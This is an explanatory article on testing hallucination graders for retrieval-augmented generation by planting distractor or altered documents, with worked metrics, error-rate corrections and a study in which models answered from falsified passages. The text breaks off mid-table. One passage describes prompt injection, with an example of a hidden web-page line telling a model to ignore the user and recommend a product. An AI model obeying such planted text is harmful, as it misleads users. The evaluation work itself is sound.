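# Testing hallucination graders for retrieval-augmented generation with injected distractor documents

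## Retrieval-augmented answers, unsupported claims and injected documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Developers have applied RAG to medical questions, legal drafting, educational chatbots and summaries of financial reports, where answers should rest on particular texts rather than on what the model learned in training. The answers still contain statements that the documents do not support. To catch these statements, developers run a second program, called a grader, which compares an answer with the documents and flags whatever lacks support.

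Graders also make mistakes, passing bad answers and flagging good ones. To measure how often this happens, the tester needs a set of answers with known faults. The tester can create one by injection, which means deliberately adding or rewriting documents so that misleading or irrelevant text enters the system at a known place. The meaning of the result depends on whether the model that wrote the answer, the grader, or both received that text.

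### How a RAG system produces an answer

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a retrieval-augmented system works. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into short chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the chunks whose vectors are closest. It then pastes the question and those chunks into the prompt, which is the text the language model receives. The language model, called the answering model from here on, writes the reply.

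The answering model does not have to use the retrieved chunks. It can still draw on what it learned in training, and it has to work out which chunk is relevant to the question. Legal research tools built on retrieval gave hallucinated answers at rates of up to 33%, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). Another survey, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), lists irrelevant, outdated and misleading search results among the causes of such failures. But answers also go wrong when the right document is in the prompt, for at least two reasons.

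The answering model may rely on its memory instead of the retrieved text. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) broke questions into small sub-questions and had three older models answer each one under three conditions: from the retrieved text only, from the text and memory together, and from memory alone. They counted the evidence as overridden when the search had found relevant text and the model failed using only that text but succeeded once it could also use memory. That happened for 28.4% of 11,007 medical sub-questions, while the search found nothing relevant for only 7.0%. The 28.4% is probably too high, because it also includes cases where a model declined to answer too readily when told to use only the text.

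Other documents in the prompt can also mislead the model. To isolate this cause, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, re-ran failed questions with only the documents that contain the answer. If the model now answered correctly, they added back the remaining search results and ran it again, so any new failure could only come from the added documents. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest systems they tested, reasoning after retrieval caused more errors than retrieval itself, and most of those reasoning errors came from distraction by conflicting documents. The questions all concerned fast-changing facts, where old and new versions of a page coexist, so the proportions may differ for a stable set of manuals.

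### Unsupported claims, and why they need not be false

A claim is a single statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. It is unsupported if the reference passages, the documents used to judge the answer, contradict it or do not contain it. "Hallucination" has many meanings in the literature, but here it means only an unsupported claim.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate both forms of unsupported claim, contradicted and absent, with the rules of a free trial. The rules limit the trial to new users, require an identity check and set a length of 14 days. An answer that opens the trial to all users contradicts the rules. An answer that adds priority email support doesn't contradict them, but the rules don't mention email support. Yu and colleagues call this second kind of claim "baseless". Other work usually calls a contradicted claim an intrinsic hallucination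 and an absent one an extrinsic hallucination. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, count a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that, according to the document, it is true.

The phrase "according to the document" matters, because support and truth come apart in both directions.

A claim can be true but unsupported. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the source text does not contain it. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured how often commercial products do this. They loaded 1,000 web documents, one per question, into three RAG products, including one sold by their own company, CustomGPT.ai. For 18 of the questions, the collected page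 lacked the answer, so a system that kept to its documents should have declined to answer. Over three rounds, or 54 trials, the Gemini product answered 53 times, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. An accuracy score would credit all 33, but a hallucination grader should flag them because the documents do not support them.

A claim can also be false even when the retrieved passages support it. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took passages reporting that attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, rose by 48% in Caitlin Clark's rookie season, and changed the figure to 35% throughout. A model that faithfully follows the altered passages answers 35%, which is fully supported by what it read but wrong.

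Graders of RAG answers generally check whether claims follow from the documents, not whether they are true. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) explicitly counts a true claim as unsupported if it does not follow from the document. This convention has a practical basis. For example, whether a subscription includes email support depends on the plan and changes over time, so the company's own documents are the only record worth checking, and anyone can audit a verdict by reading them. However, this kind of grader offers no protection against a document that is wrong.

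### The main kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. The developer pastes in the passages and the answer, or a single claim, and asks whether the passages support it. This is how Do Rosario and Atef set up GPT-6 Astra. Their prompt told the model to judge from the evidence alone, to reject a claim if any material part of it was missing, contradicted or numerically wrong, and to reply with only the verdict. This kind of grader needs no training data, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found a basic prompted judge competitive with more elaborate detectors. But it is expensive. The GPT-6 Astra setup cost $8.93 per thousand claims.

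A second approach trains a much smaller model solely for entailment, which means judging whether a claim follows from a given text. The model is trained on labeled pairs of documents and claims, and it returns a verdict or a probability. Si and colleagues built FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that also writes a short explanation. They trained it on examples generated by a larger model, and it outscored GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025, across 12 collections of test claims.

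Cheap and costly graders can have similar overall accuracy but make different errors. Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra with jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that returns a verdict with a probability and writes no text, on the same 495 human-labelled claims. Their accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was about equal (73.8% and 73.3%), and jev cost roughly five cents per thousand claims. But jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra approved 14.1%. This difference matters more than the similar averages when a grader is meant to stop unsupported claims, so the rates of approving unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones need to be reported separately.

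Pipelines split an answer into claims before judging it. An early example, *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), used one prompt to split the answer into short statements and another to decide whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is the share of statements that are supported. The pipeline of Yu and colleagues is stricter and more laborious. It checks each claim against overlapping windows of 25 sentences, then against the full text, and flags the whole answer if any claim fails. The second check matters when the evidence is scattered. In the free-trial example, confirming that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days requires combining three sentences, and a narrow window may hold only some of them.

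Splitting answers into claims seems to help. On 408 answers with carefully revised labels, the full pipeline flagged 72% of the answers that contained a hallucination, while a single direct prompt to the same underlying model flagged 63%, and about the same share of each method's flags were correct. But splitting can also introduce errors, because a claim that loses its "not" or its "up to" no longer means what the answer said. Either a prompted model or a small trained one can do the checking within the pipeline.

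### Three kinds of distractor

A distractor is a document among the retrieved ones that does not help answer the question correctly. Distractors relate to the question in different ways, and their effects vary widely.

An unrelated distractor has nothing to do with the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) drew these documents at random from another dataset. A related but unhelpful distractor, which researchers often call a "hard negative", shares the question's topic, and often its names and vocabulary, but doesn't contain the answer. Lee and colleagues had a language model write such texts from the test questions, then filtered out any that might help.

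On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with clean input, 85.0% with a random document added and 37.4% with a hard negative added. On SealQA, a set of difficult search questions, it scored 65.6%, 65.1% and 64.0% under the same conditions. So adding a document labeled a hard negative does not always make a test much harder. *MUDDLE* (2026) also reviews earlier research that found some off-topic documents improve answers.

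A false distractor contains a statement that contradicts the correct answer, and it is easy to make. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes giving a small open model, Mistral-7B, a question and its right answer, and having it write five snippets of two or three sentences that give a wrong answer. Other testers edit a genuine document. The edit has to change the answer itself, which simple negation often fails to do. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) notes that a negated passage keeps nearly all the names of the original, so a model may still pick out the right name from the negated sentence.

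Outdated pages belong with the false distractors, although every sentence in them was once true, because they give wrong answers to questions about the present. They are a mild kind, however. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 144 questions about changing facts, and it answered 70.8% correctly when it saw only the right documents. Accuracy fell to 64.6% with outdated pages added, and to 55.6% when related pages that answer a slightly different question were mixed in. It fell to 43.1% when the mix also included fabricated pages and old pages with fresh dates, and to 34.0% after the removal of web addresses that could have helped identify the fakes. The amount of text stayed roughly constant, so the drop comes from the kind of distractor and not from the length of the prompt.

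Injecting distractor documents is different from what security researchers call prompt injection, where a document contains hidden instructions for the model. For example, a web page may include a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any language model to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. The test there is whether the model obeys. A distractor contains no instructions, only text that a careful reader would set aside or weigh against the rest. Ni and colleagues treat attacks through the document store under safety, separately from the ordinary reliability of answers. Tests of graders with distractors belong under reliability.

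### Who reads the injected document

Suppose a software company allows a full refund on an annual subscription within 30 days of purchase. A tester makes a false copy of the refund policy, changing only the period to 60 days. A customer asks how long the refund period lasts. The tester can replace the true policy with the false copy in any of three places.

| Who reads the false copy | Likely answer | Grader checks against | Correct verdict |
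| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the answering model | "within 60 days" | True policy (30 days) | Unsupported |
| Only the grader | "within 30 days" | False copy (60 days) | Unsupported, though true |
| Both | "within 60 days" | False copy (60 days) | Supported, though false |

The top and bottom rows contain the same answer, word for word, and it misleads the customer equally in both. But the correct verdict is "unsupported" when the grader is given the true policy and "supported" when it is given the false copy. If a grader in the bottom row flagged "60 days" because it had learned the company's real policy in training, it would help the customer but still be wrong by the convention.

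When only the answering model reads the false copy, the test measures whether a grader with accurate documents catches an answer based on false ones. Selvam and Ghosh designed their test this way, with graders that saw only the original passages. When the grader reads the same false document as the answering model, it has no basis in the text for rejecting the answer, so a high approval rate may only mean that the grader is working as intended.

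The example replaces one document with another, but real search results are more likely to contain both copies. One passage then supports "60 days" and another contradicts it, so the correct verdict depends on the rule chosen for handling conflicts. In the first pass of Yu and colleagues' pipeline, a contradiction in any window overrides support in another, so "30 days" and "60 days" could both be marked as contradicted, although the later check against the full text can revise this. Under a rule that one supporting passage is enough, both would pass. Neither rule identifies the true answer, so a tester who mixes true and false copies has to specify which ones are the reference passages and report that choice with the results.

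Unrelated distractors avoid this problem. If the tester keeps the true refund policy and adds the company's parking rules to what the grader reads, the correct verdict on every sentence about refunds stays the same, so any verdict that changes is the grader's error.

### Why testers inject documents

Naturally occurring errors are scarce. The three products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested were factually right 97% to 98% of the time when they gave an answer. At that rate, a tester who wanted 100 wrong answers would have to ask a system between 3,300 and 5,000 questions and then find the errors. Injecting documents produces errors much faster and lets the tester choose their type, such as a wrong number or a swapped name.

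The labels also take almost no work to produce. A tester who changed 48% to 35% already knows what the error is and which passages refute it, and can check whether a grader that flags the answer does so for the right reason. Chen and colleagues collected real errors instead, and needed as many as six human annotations per example, with source passages of up to 94,000 characters.

Injecting altered documents gives testers less control over the labels than it seems to. Selvam and Ghosh collected 897 answers from models that had read only altered passages, and just under half asserted the planted value. Others refused to answer, reported a conflict, gave both figures or avoided the point, so somebody still has to check whether each answer adopted the false content. Chen and colleagues call control over the labels an illusion in the related practice of prompting a model to hallucinate, because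 the model may not comply and the supposedly clean answers may contain errors of their own. The second problem also applies to injected documents. An answer can avoid the planted error but make a different one, and a grader that correctly flags it will be scored as raising a false alarm.

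## Catch rate, false positive rate and what follows from them

A tester who knows which answers are unsupported can check a grader's verdicts and count four outcomes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, and the grader has a catch rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported answers | 34 caught | 6 missed | 40 |
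| Supported answers | 96 false alarms | 864 rightly passed | 960 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of unsupported answers that the grader flags (34 of 40). The false positive rate is the share of supported answers that it flags (96 of 960). Papers differ over which outcome they call "positive", so elsewhere "false positive rate" can mean the share of unsupported claims that the grader passes.

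Someone who reviews the 130 flagged answers will find that only 34 of them are unsupported. This share, 26%, is the grader's precision. It is low because supported answers outnumber unsupported ones by 24 to 1, so even a modest error rate on them produces many false alarms. With c for the catch rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

precision = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

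Raising precision to 50% at the same catch rate would require cutting the false positive rate to about 3.5%. The grader is still useful, because only 0.7% of the answers it passes are unsupported, compared with 4% of all answers, and the reviewer reads 130 answers instead of 1,000.

### Measures that change with the base rate

Injection can make unsupported answers far more common in a test than in real use. The last two columns below show results for the same grader, with the same two rates, on the set above and on a set in which half of the 1,000 answers are unsupported.

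| Measure | Formula | 4% unsupported | 50% unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | caught / unsupported | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | false alarms / supported | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | (catch rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy | (caught + rightly passed) / all | 89.8% | 87.5% |
| Precision | caught / flagged | 26% | 89% |
| F1 | 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed) | 40% | 87% |
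| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (caught × rightly passed − false alarms × missed) / √(flagged × passed × unsupported × supported) | 0.44 | 0.75 |

F1, which combines precision and catch rate, more than doubles here even though the grader has not changed. MCC also rises; it is 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the labels and 1 when they agree perfectly. Accuracy barely changes, but a program that never flags anything would be 96% accurate on the first set. A reader can calculate the false positive rate from a paper's precision and catch rate if the base rate is known.

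Which grader ranks higher can depend on the measure. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two graders on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a rule. The first caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second grader scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. They recommend balanced accuracy because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. If two models differ in their true violation rates, the rates at which a grader flags them differ by that amount multiplied by the catch rate minus the false positive rate (c − f), so a grader with a larger c − f shows the difference more clearly. But the first grader also raised 64 more false alarms while catching only 16 more violations, and a team with few reviewers might reasonably prefer the second.

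Many graders return a score instead of a verdict. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well these scores separate unsupported answers from supported ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The base rate doesn't affect AUROC.

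*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with human annotations. GPT-5.4-mini had similar AUROCs on question answering (88.8%) and on texts written from structured data (86.8%), but its F1 was 60.0% on question answering and 86.2% on the structured-data texts. DeBERTa-v3-large, a small trained grader, had an AUROC of 49.0% on the structured-data texts, no better than guessing, yet its F1 was 78.3%. A program that flags every answer gets the same F1 when 64% of the answers contain a hallucination.

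### From single claims to whole answers

When a grader flags a whole answer because any one claim fails, a small error rate per claim can produce a much larger one per answer. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, an answer with 20 claims, all sound, has a 0.98^20, or 67%, chance of passing, so the grader wrongly flags 33% of such answers. This assumes that errors on different claims are independent. If the errors cluster in certain answers, the grader wrongly flags fewer answers.

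To keep the false positive rate for 20-claim answers at 10%, the grader's false positive rate per claim would have to be about 0.5%. Answer length also distorts comparisons between systems. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, a system that makes five claims per answer has about 10% of its sound answers flagged. It therefore looks much more reliable than a system that makes 20, even if neither makes any unsupported claims.

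The catch rate rises with length too, partly because longer answers contain more sound claims that the grader can flag by mistake. Suppose one claim in a 20-claim answer is unsupported and the grader catches such claims 85% of the time. It will flag about 90% of these answers, because in another 5% it misses the unsupported claim but flags a sound one. A test that only records whether the grader flagged the answer will count that 5% as catches.

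*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this any-claim rule with a classifier that judged one sentence at a time. On single sentences, its precision was 79.0% and its catch rate was 74.3%. On whole answers from the same model, precision fell to 63.9% and the catch rate rose to 89.8%. Both figures moved in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but the rule may not explain the whole change, because the share of hallucinated items also differs between sentences and answers.

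### Thresholds

A grader that returns a score needs a threshold, the score at which it flags an answer instead of passing it. A stricter threshold catches more unsupported answers but also raises more false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a grader can have a good AUROC and still perform badly at the threshold in use.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, by then an old model, to score answers from 0 to 1 for how well the documents supported them. Answers that scored at least 0.8 passed. The test covered 100 answers from each of 12 datasets, with reference labels produced by language models. AUROC ranged from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on a set of expert questions. At the 0.8 threshold, MCC ranged from 0.04, which is close to useless, to 0.62.

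A grader's ranking of answers can be good while its threshold is poor, or the reverse. The grader had an AUROC of 80.0% and an MCC of 0.17 on questions about a car manual, and 78.7% and 0.45 on questions about financial reports. It separated supported from unsupported answers about equally well on both, so 0.8 was probably a poor threshold for the car manual. A shortage of unsupported answers could also have lowered the MCC, since Zeloni and colleagues could balance the labels only where the dataset allowed it.

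A tester who tries many thresholds on the test data, keeps the best one, and reports the grader's performance on the same data will overstate that performance. The chosen threshold partly reflects the grader's real behavior and partly reflects chance features of the sample, which new answers won't share.

Picking the best cutoff from a small sample can make the catch rate look higher than it is. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that drew repeated samples from 13,255 people who had filled in a postnatal depression questionnaire and picked the best cutoff for each sample. In samples of 100 people, the chosen cutoff ranged from 5 to 17, and the catch rate was 7 percentage points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, it was 1 point too high.

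A threshold is a single fitted number, while a trained grader has many, and the grader's scores on its own training data can be almost meaningless. One of the classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained had an F1 of 99.8% on the training sentences and 75.1% on other sentences. Thresholds and trained graders both need separate labeled data for fitting and scoring. Parchiev and colleagues set their thresholds on a training split, and Zeloni and colleagues froze the prompt and threshold before they scored any test answer.

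### Correcting a measured hallucination rate

Developers often report their system's hallucination rate as the share of answers that a grader flags. In the first example, that figure would be 13%, although only 4% of the answers are unsupported. Developers who know the grader's two error rates can use simple algebra to calculate the true rate from the flagged share.

Let p be the share of answers that the grader flags. Some flags fall on unsupported answers, which make up a share b of the total, and the rest fall on supported ones:

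p = c × b + f × (1 − b)

Collecting the terms in b gives p = f + (c − f) × b, and therefore:

b = (p − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, with the condition that c exceeds f. For the first example, it gives (0.13 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 4%, which is the correct rate. If the same grader flags 20% of a new set of answers, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 13.3%.

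Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language models as graders and work out when the raw flag rate is too high or too low. For a grader with the rates used here, it is too high when fewer than 40% of answers are unsupported and too low when more are, so it can exaggerate the faults of a good system and understate those of a bad one.

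The formula gives a negative estimate if the grader flags fewer answers than its false positive rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for GPT-5.4's errors in judging whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false positive rate was 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar.

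A grader with a low catch rate can flag nothing even when defects are present. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed grader with a catch rate of around 20% that flagged nothing in one set of conversations. That result was almost no evidence that the conversations were free of defects. The study measured the catch rate on patterns of defects, but flag rates count individual turns of a conversation, so the paper offers its corrected figures only as rough illustrations. The same mismatch arises in RAG if a tester measures the catch rate on claims and uses it to correct a flag rate for whole answers.

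### When the error rates do not carry over

The estimate of 13.3% depends on the false positive rate still being 10% in the new set of answers. If it is really 18%, the same 20% flag rate gives (0.20 − 0.18) / 0.67, or about 3%, so the original estimate is more than four times the true rate. Longer answers can cause this change. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, its false positive rate rises from about 10% to about 18% when sound answers grow from five claims to ten.

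Lee, Zeng and colleagues allow the base rate to differ between the labeled answers and the new ones, but assume that the grader's catch rate and false positive rate are the same in both sets. Under this assumption, a test in which half the answers are unsupported can be used for a system in which 4% are. The assumption also requires injected errors to be about as hard to catch as the errors that occur in use, which the tester cannot take for granted.

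Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader's rates measured on one model's answers can be badly wrong for another's. The test used multiple-choice biology questions, without retrieved documents. The grader, Gemma 4 31B, read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right choice. It accepted the reasoning behind 97.5% of right answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3 12B.

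Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%, and the grader's raw score was 66.7%. Correcting that score with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers made it much less accurate, at 41.7%. Using rates measured on Gemma 3's own answers gave 57.0%, with an interval from 0% to 100%. The grader was only slightly better than chance on those answers, so c − f was small, and dividing by it magnified every error in the numerator. Fiedler got a closer estimate, 80.5%, with PPI++, which starts from human labels for the model's own answers and gives a weak grader little weight. When the grader is poor, it may be necessary to label more answers by hand.

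In RAG, too, a grader's catch rate seems to depend on which model wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues ran several graders, including the off-the-shelf products TruLens and RefChecker, on questions about financial reports. TruLens caught 53.9% of the hallucinated answers from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6b, and 96.4% of those from GPT-4.1-mini. RefChecker caught 68.8% and 12.1%, respectively. Language models supplied the labels, and one of the labelers was different for the two answering models, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a catch rate measured on one model's answers is a weak basis for correcting a grader's results on another's.

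### How many labeled answers a test needs

The catch rate of 85% in the first example comes from only 40 unsupported answers. A 95% confidence interval shows how far it could be from the grader's long-run rate. For a measured rate r from n answers, the Wilson interval is:

( r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The interval for the catch rate is 71% to 93%. The interval for the false positive rate is much narrower, 8.3% to 12.1%, because it is based on 960 supported answers. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the total of 1,000 answers.

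*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, over the textbook formula r ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n ). In the paper's simulations with 100 test items, the textbook interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. It also has zero width when the measured rate is 0% or 100%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly.

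If a grader makes no errors on n answers, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. With a true error rate of r, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. A grader that raises no false alarms on 50 supported answers could still have a false positive rate of 6%, which would mean about 58 false alarms among the 960 supported answers in the first example.

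These formulas assume that the answers are independent. Injection tests often violate this, because several models answer the same question or one question appears with several altered documents. A grader that misreads a document will probably err on all the answers that depend on it. If a test set has four answers to each of 50 questions, and the grader's errors within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers provide only as much information as 80 independent ones.

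The usual solution is to resample by question. The tester draws at random from the 50 questions 50 times, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each drawn question together, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports intervals made this way, but resamples whole papers instead of questions. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that their standard resampling intervals were too narrow for small samples.

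Comparing two graders takes a lot of data. Suppose one has a true catch rate of 85% and the other 90%, and the tester runs each on a separate set of n unsupported answers. The standard error of the difference in measured catch rates is √( 0.85 × 0.15/n + 0.90 × 0.10/n ). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 680 unsupported answers for each grader. If 4% of a system's answers are unsupported, it would have to write about 17,000 answers to produce one such set.

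Giving both graders the same answers reduces the number of answers needed, since only those they disagree on help distinguish the graders. If they disagree on 10% of the unsupported answers, about 310 unsupported answers are enough.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate inherits the uncertainty of all three rates that go into it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive its approximate variance. With n graded answers, and error rates measured on u unsupported and s supported ones, it is:

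( p(1 − p)/n + b² × c(1 − c)/u + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/s ) / (c − f)²

If the 20% flag rate comes from 1,000 answers, and the grader's rates were measured on 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers, the estimate of 13.3% has an interval of roughly 6% to 21%, before any small-sample adjustment. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate. Labeling 900 supported answers instead of 100 narrows the interval to 9% to 18%, while adding more unsupported answers would hardly narrow it. A test that measures only how many planted errors a grader catches is therefore a poor basis for correcting a low hallucination rate.

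### The wording of the grader's task

A larger sample cannot fix a mismatch between what the grader looks for and what the labels mean. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using each of five search methods, and again with no documents. They scored the answers with the faithfulness metric from DeepEval, an open-source testing toolkit, and also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

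Answers written without any context scored 0.978, higher than the 0.893 to 0.902 for answers written from retrieved documents. The metric counted only claims that contradicted the context, and nothing can contradict an empty context. It therefore flagged almost none of the factual claims in the no-context answers, although all of them were unsupported.

A metric's name does little to prevent this. Bal and Puhan define faithfulness in their method description as whether the context supports every claim in the answer, but they explain only with the results that DeepEval checks for contradictions. Their measure of whether an answer addressed the question did reveal a problem, falling from at least 0.658 with documents to 0.287 without them.

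An injection test that plants only contradictions can miss a grader's failure to flag unsupported claims. If a tester changes a refund period from 30 days to 60, a grader that looks only for contradictions may catch every such change but would still pass an invented promise of priority email support. To measure both kinds of failure, the test needs claims that contradict the reference passages and claims that are absent from them, with a separate catch rate for each.

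## Tests that hide the misleading passages from the grader

Selvam and Ghosh designed their test mainly to learn whether a model grades its own answers more leniently. They took 300 questions from GaRAGe, a collection with human-written answers and labeled passages, and altered one fact behind each question. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and then the same three models graded the answers using only the original passages.

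The graders caught most of the planted errors. Their false alarm rate was much harder to determine, because many answers that avoided the planted error contained a different one.

### Altering one fact in every passage

For each question, a language model picks one fact that the answer depends on and that appears in both the human answer and the passages. The model replaces it with a plausible false value, such as changing the rise in WNBA attendance from 48% to 35%, and rewrites every passage that states or implies the original. The attendance change affected three passages. Across all 300 records, the median was two passages and the maximum was 14.

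Altering some facts takes more than replacing a number. One question was about the outcome of trials involving Abbott and Mead Johnson. The original passages report a verdict for the defense, a win for the companies and rising share prices. To reverse the verdict, the model also had to change the win to a loss and the rise in share prices to a fall, since rising prices would have revealed the true verdict.

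Each altered record then goes through five checks, which Selvam and Ghosh call gates. A language model runs the checks, with an automatic search for traces of the original value. The last column of the table below gives invented examples of failures.

| Gate | Requirement | How the attendance record could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type validity | The new value is the same kind of thing and fits the sentence | "48%" becomes "Indiana" |
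| Answer causality | A faithful answer would change | The model alters the name of an arena instead |
| Global consistency | Every rewritten passage supports the new value and none supports the old one | One passage still reports a 48% rise |
| No leakage | The original value and any details that reveal it are gone | A passage gives both years' totals, so a reader can calculate 48% |
| Contradiction | The original passages support the old value and contradict the new one | "48%" becomes "nearly half" |

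The gates prevent two kinds of labeling error. If 48% remained in one passage, an answer of 48% would seem to come from the model's memory, even though the model could have read it in that passage. If the original passages did not contradict the new value, a grader that accepted an answer with that value would be penalized for missing an error that did not exist.

Of the 300 records, 275 passed every gate, and the main results use only those. One of the 25 failures involved a question about the benefits and risks of Ethereum 2.0, an upgrade to a cryptocurrency network, for long-term investors. In the altered text, 17 of 19 past upgrades had moved the price, instead of two. A good answer to the question doesn't need to mention that number.

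### Checking what each answer adopted

The answering models had instructions to use only the passages, cite them, and refuse if the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. GPT-5.4 then compared each of the 897 usable answers with the details of the alteration and labeled how the answering model had handled the altered fact.

| What the answer did | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | All |
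| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asserted the planted value | 51.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 48.7% |
| Gave both values | 6.7% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Asserted the original value | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Reported conflicting evidence | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Refused or found the evidence insufficient | 5.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Went off-task or avoided the altered fact | 32.4% | 16.4% | 25.4% | 24.7% |

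Few answers relied on the model's memory of the original fact. Most answers that avoided the planted error were refusals or discussed something else. Grok refused more than four times as often as GPT-5.4, which more often wrote an answer that did not address the altered fact.

Adoption rates depend heavily on a test's design, so a tester cannot borrow one from another study. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which are models that run many searches before they answer. Each of its 100 tasks had a correct answer that the agent could piece together from several records. The testers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright. On tasks that the agent had solved without this document, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer in 80% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 73%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 98%. These rates are higher than those in the table, although the true records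 were still available. One likely reason is that the tasks asked for a single name or value, which leaves little room for an evasive answer.

The timing of the injection matters too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, inserted misleading documents at different stages of an agent's work. On average, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived before the research began, and in 44.2% when it arrived during the search for evidence. The rate rose sharply when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

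Searching an answer for the planted words does not reliably show whether it adopted the planted claim. Zhu and colleagues counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion, since a report can also quote a claim to refute it. Selvam and Ghosh changed passages to say that National Dog Month discourages people from adopting dogs, when the originals say that it encourages them. One answer drew no conclusion and noted that the passages made both claims, so it contained the planted claim without adopting it. That answer also suggests that a mention of the original fact survived the rewriting.

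GPT-5.4 assigned the labels, and it was also one of the answering models and one of the graders. If it makes the same errors on certain answers as both labeler and grader, its verdicts will agree with the labels more often than they should.

### How many planted errors the graders caught

Each grader received the question, the answer and the original passages, with no sign that anyone had altered anything. It had to classify whether the answer contained a factual error, identify the wrong claim and cite the passage that refuted it. The full experiment produced 2,683 verdicts, 2,458 of them on validated records.

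| What the answer did | Flagged, when the answer adopted the planted error | Flagged, when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asserted the planted value | 1,025 of 1,212 | – |
| Gave both values | 88 of 132 | 0 of 3 |
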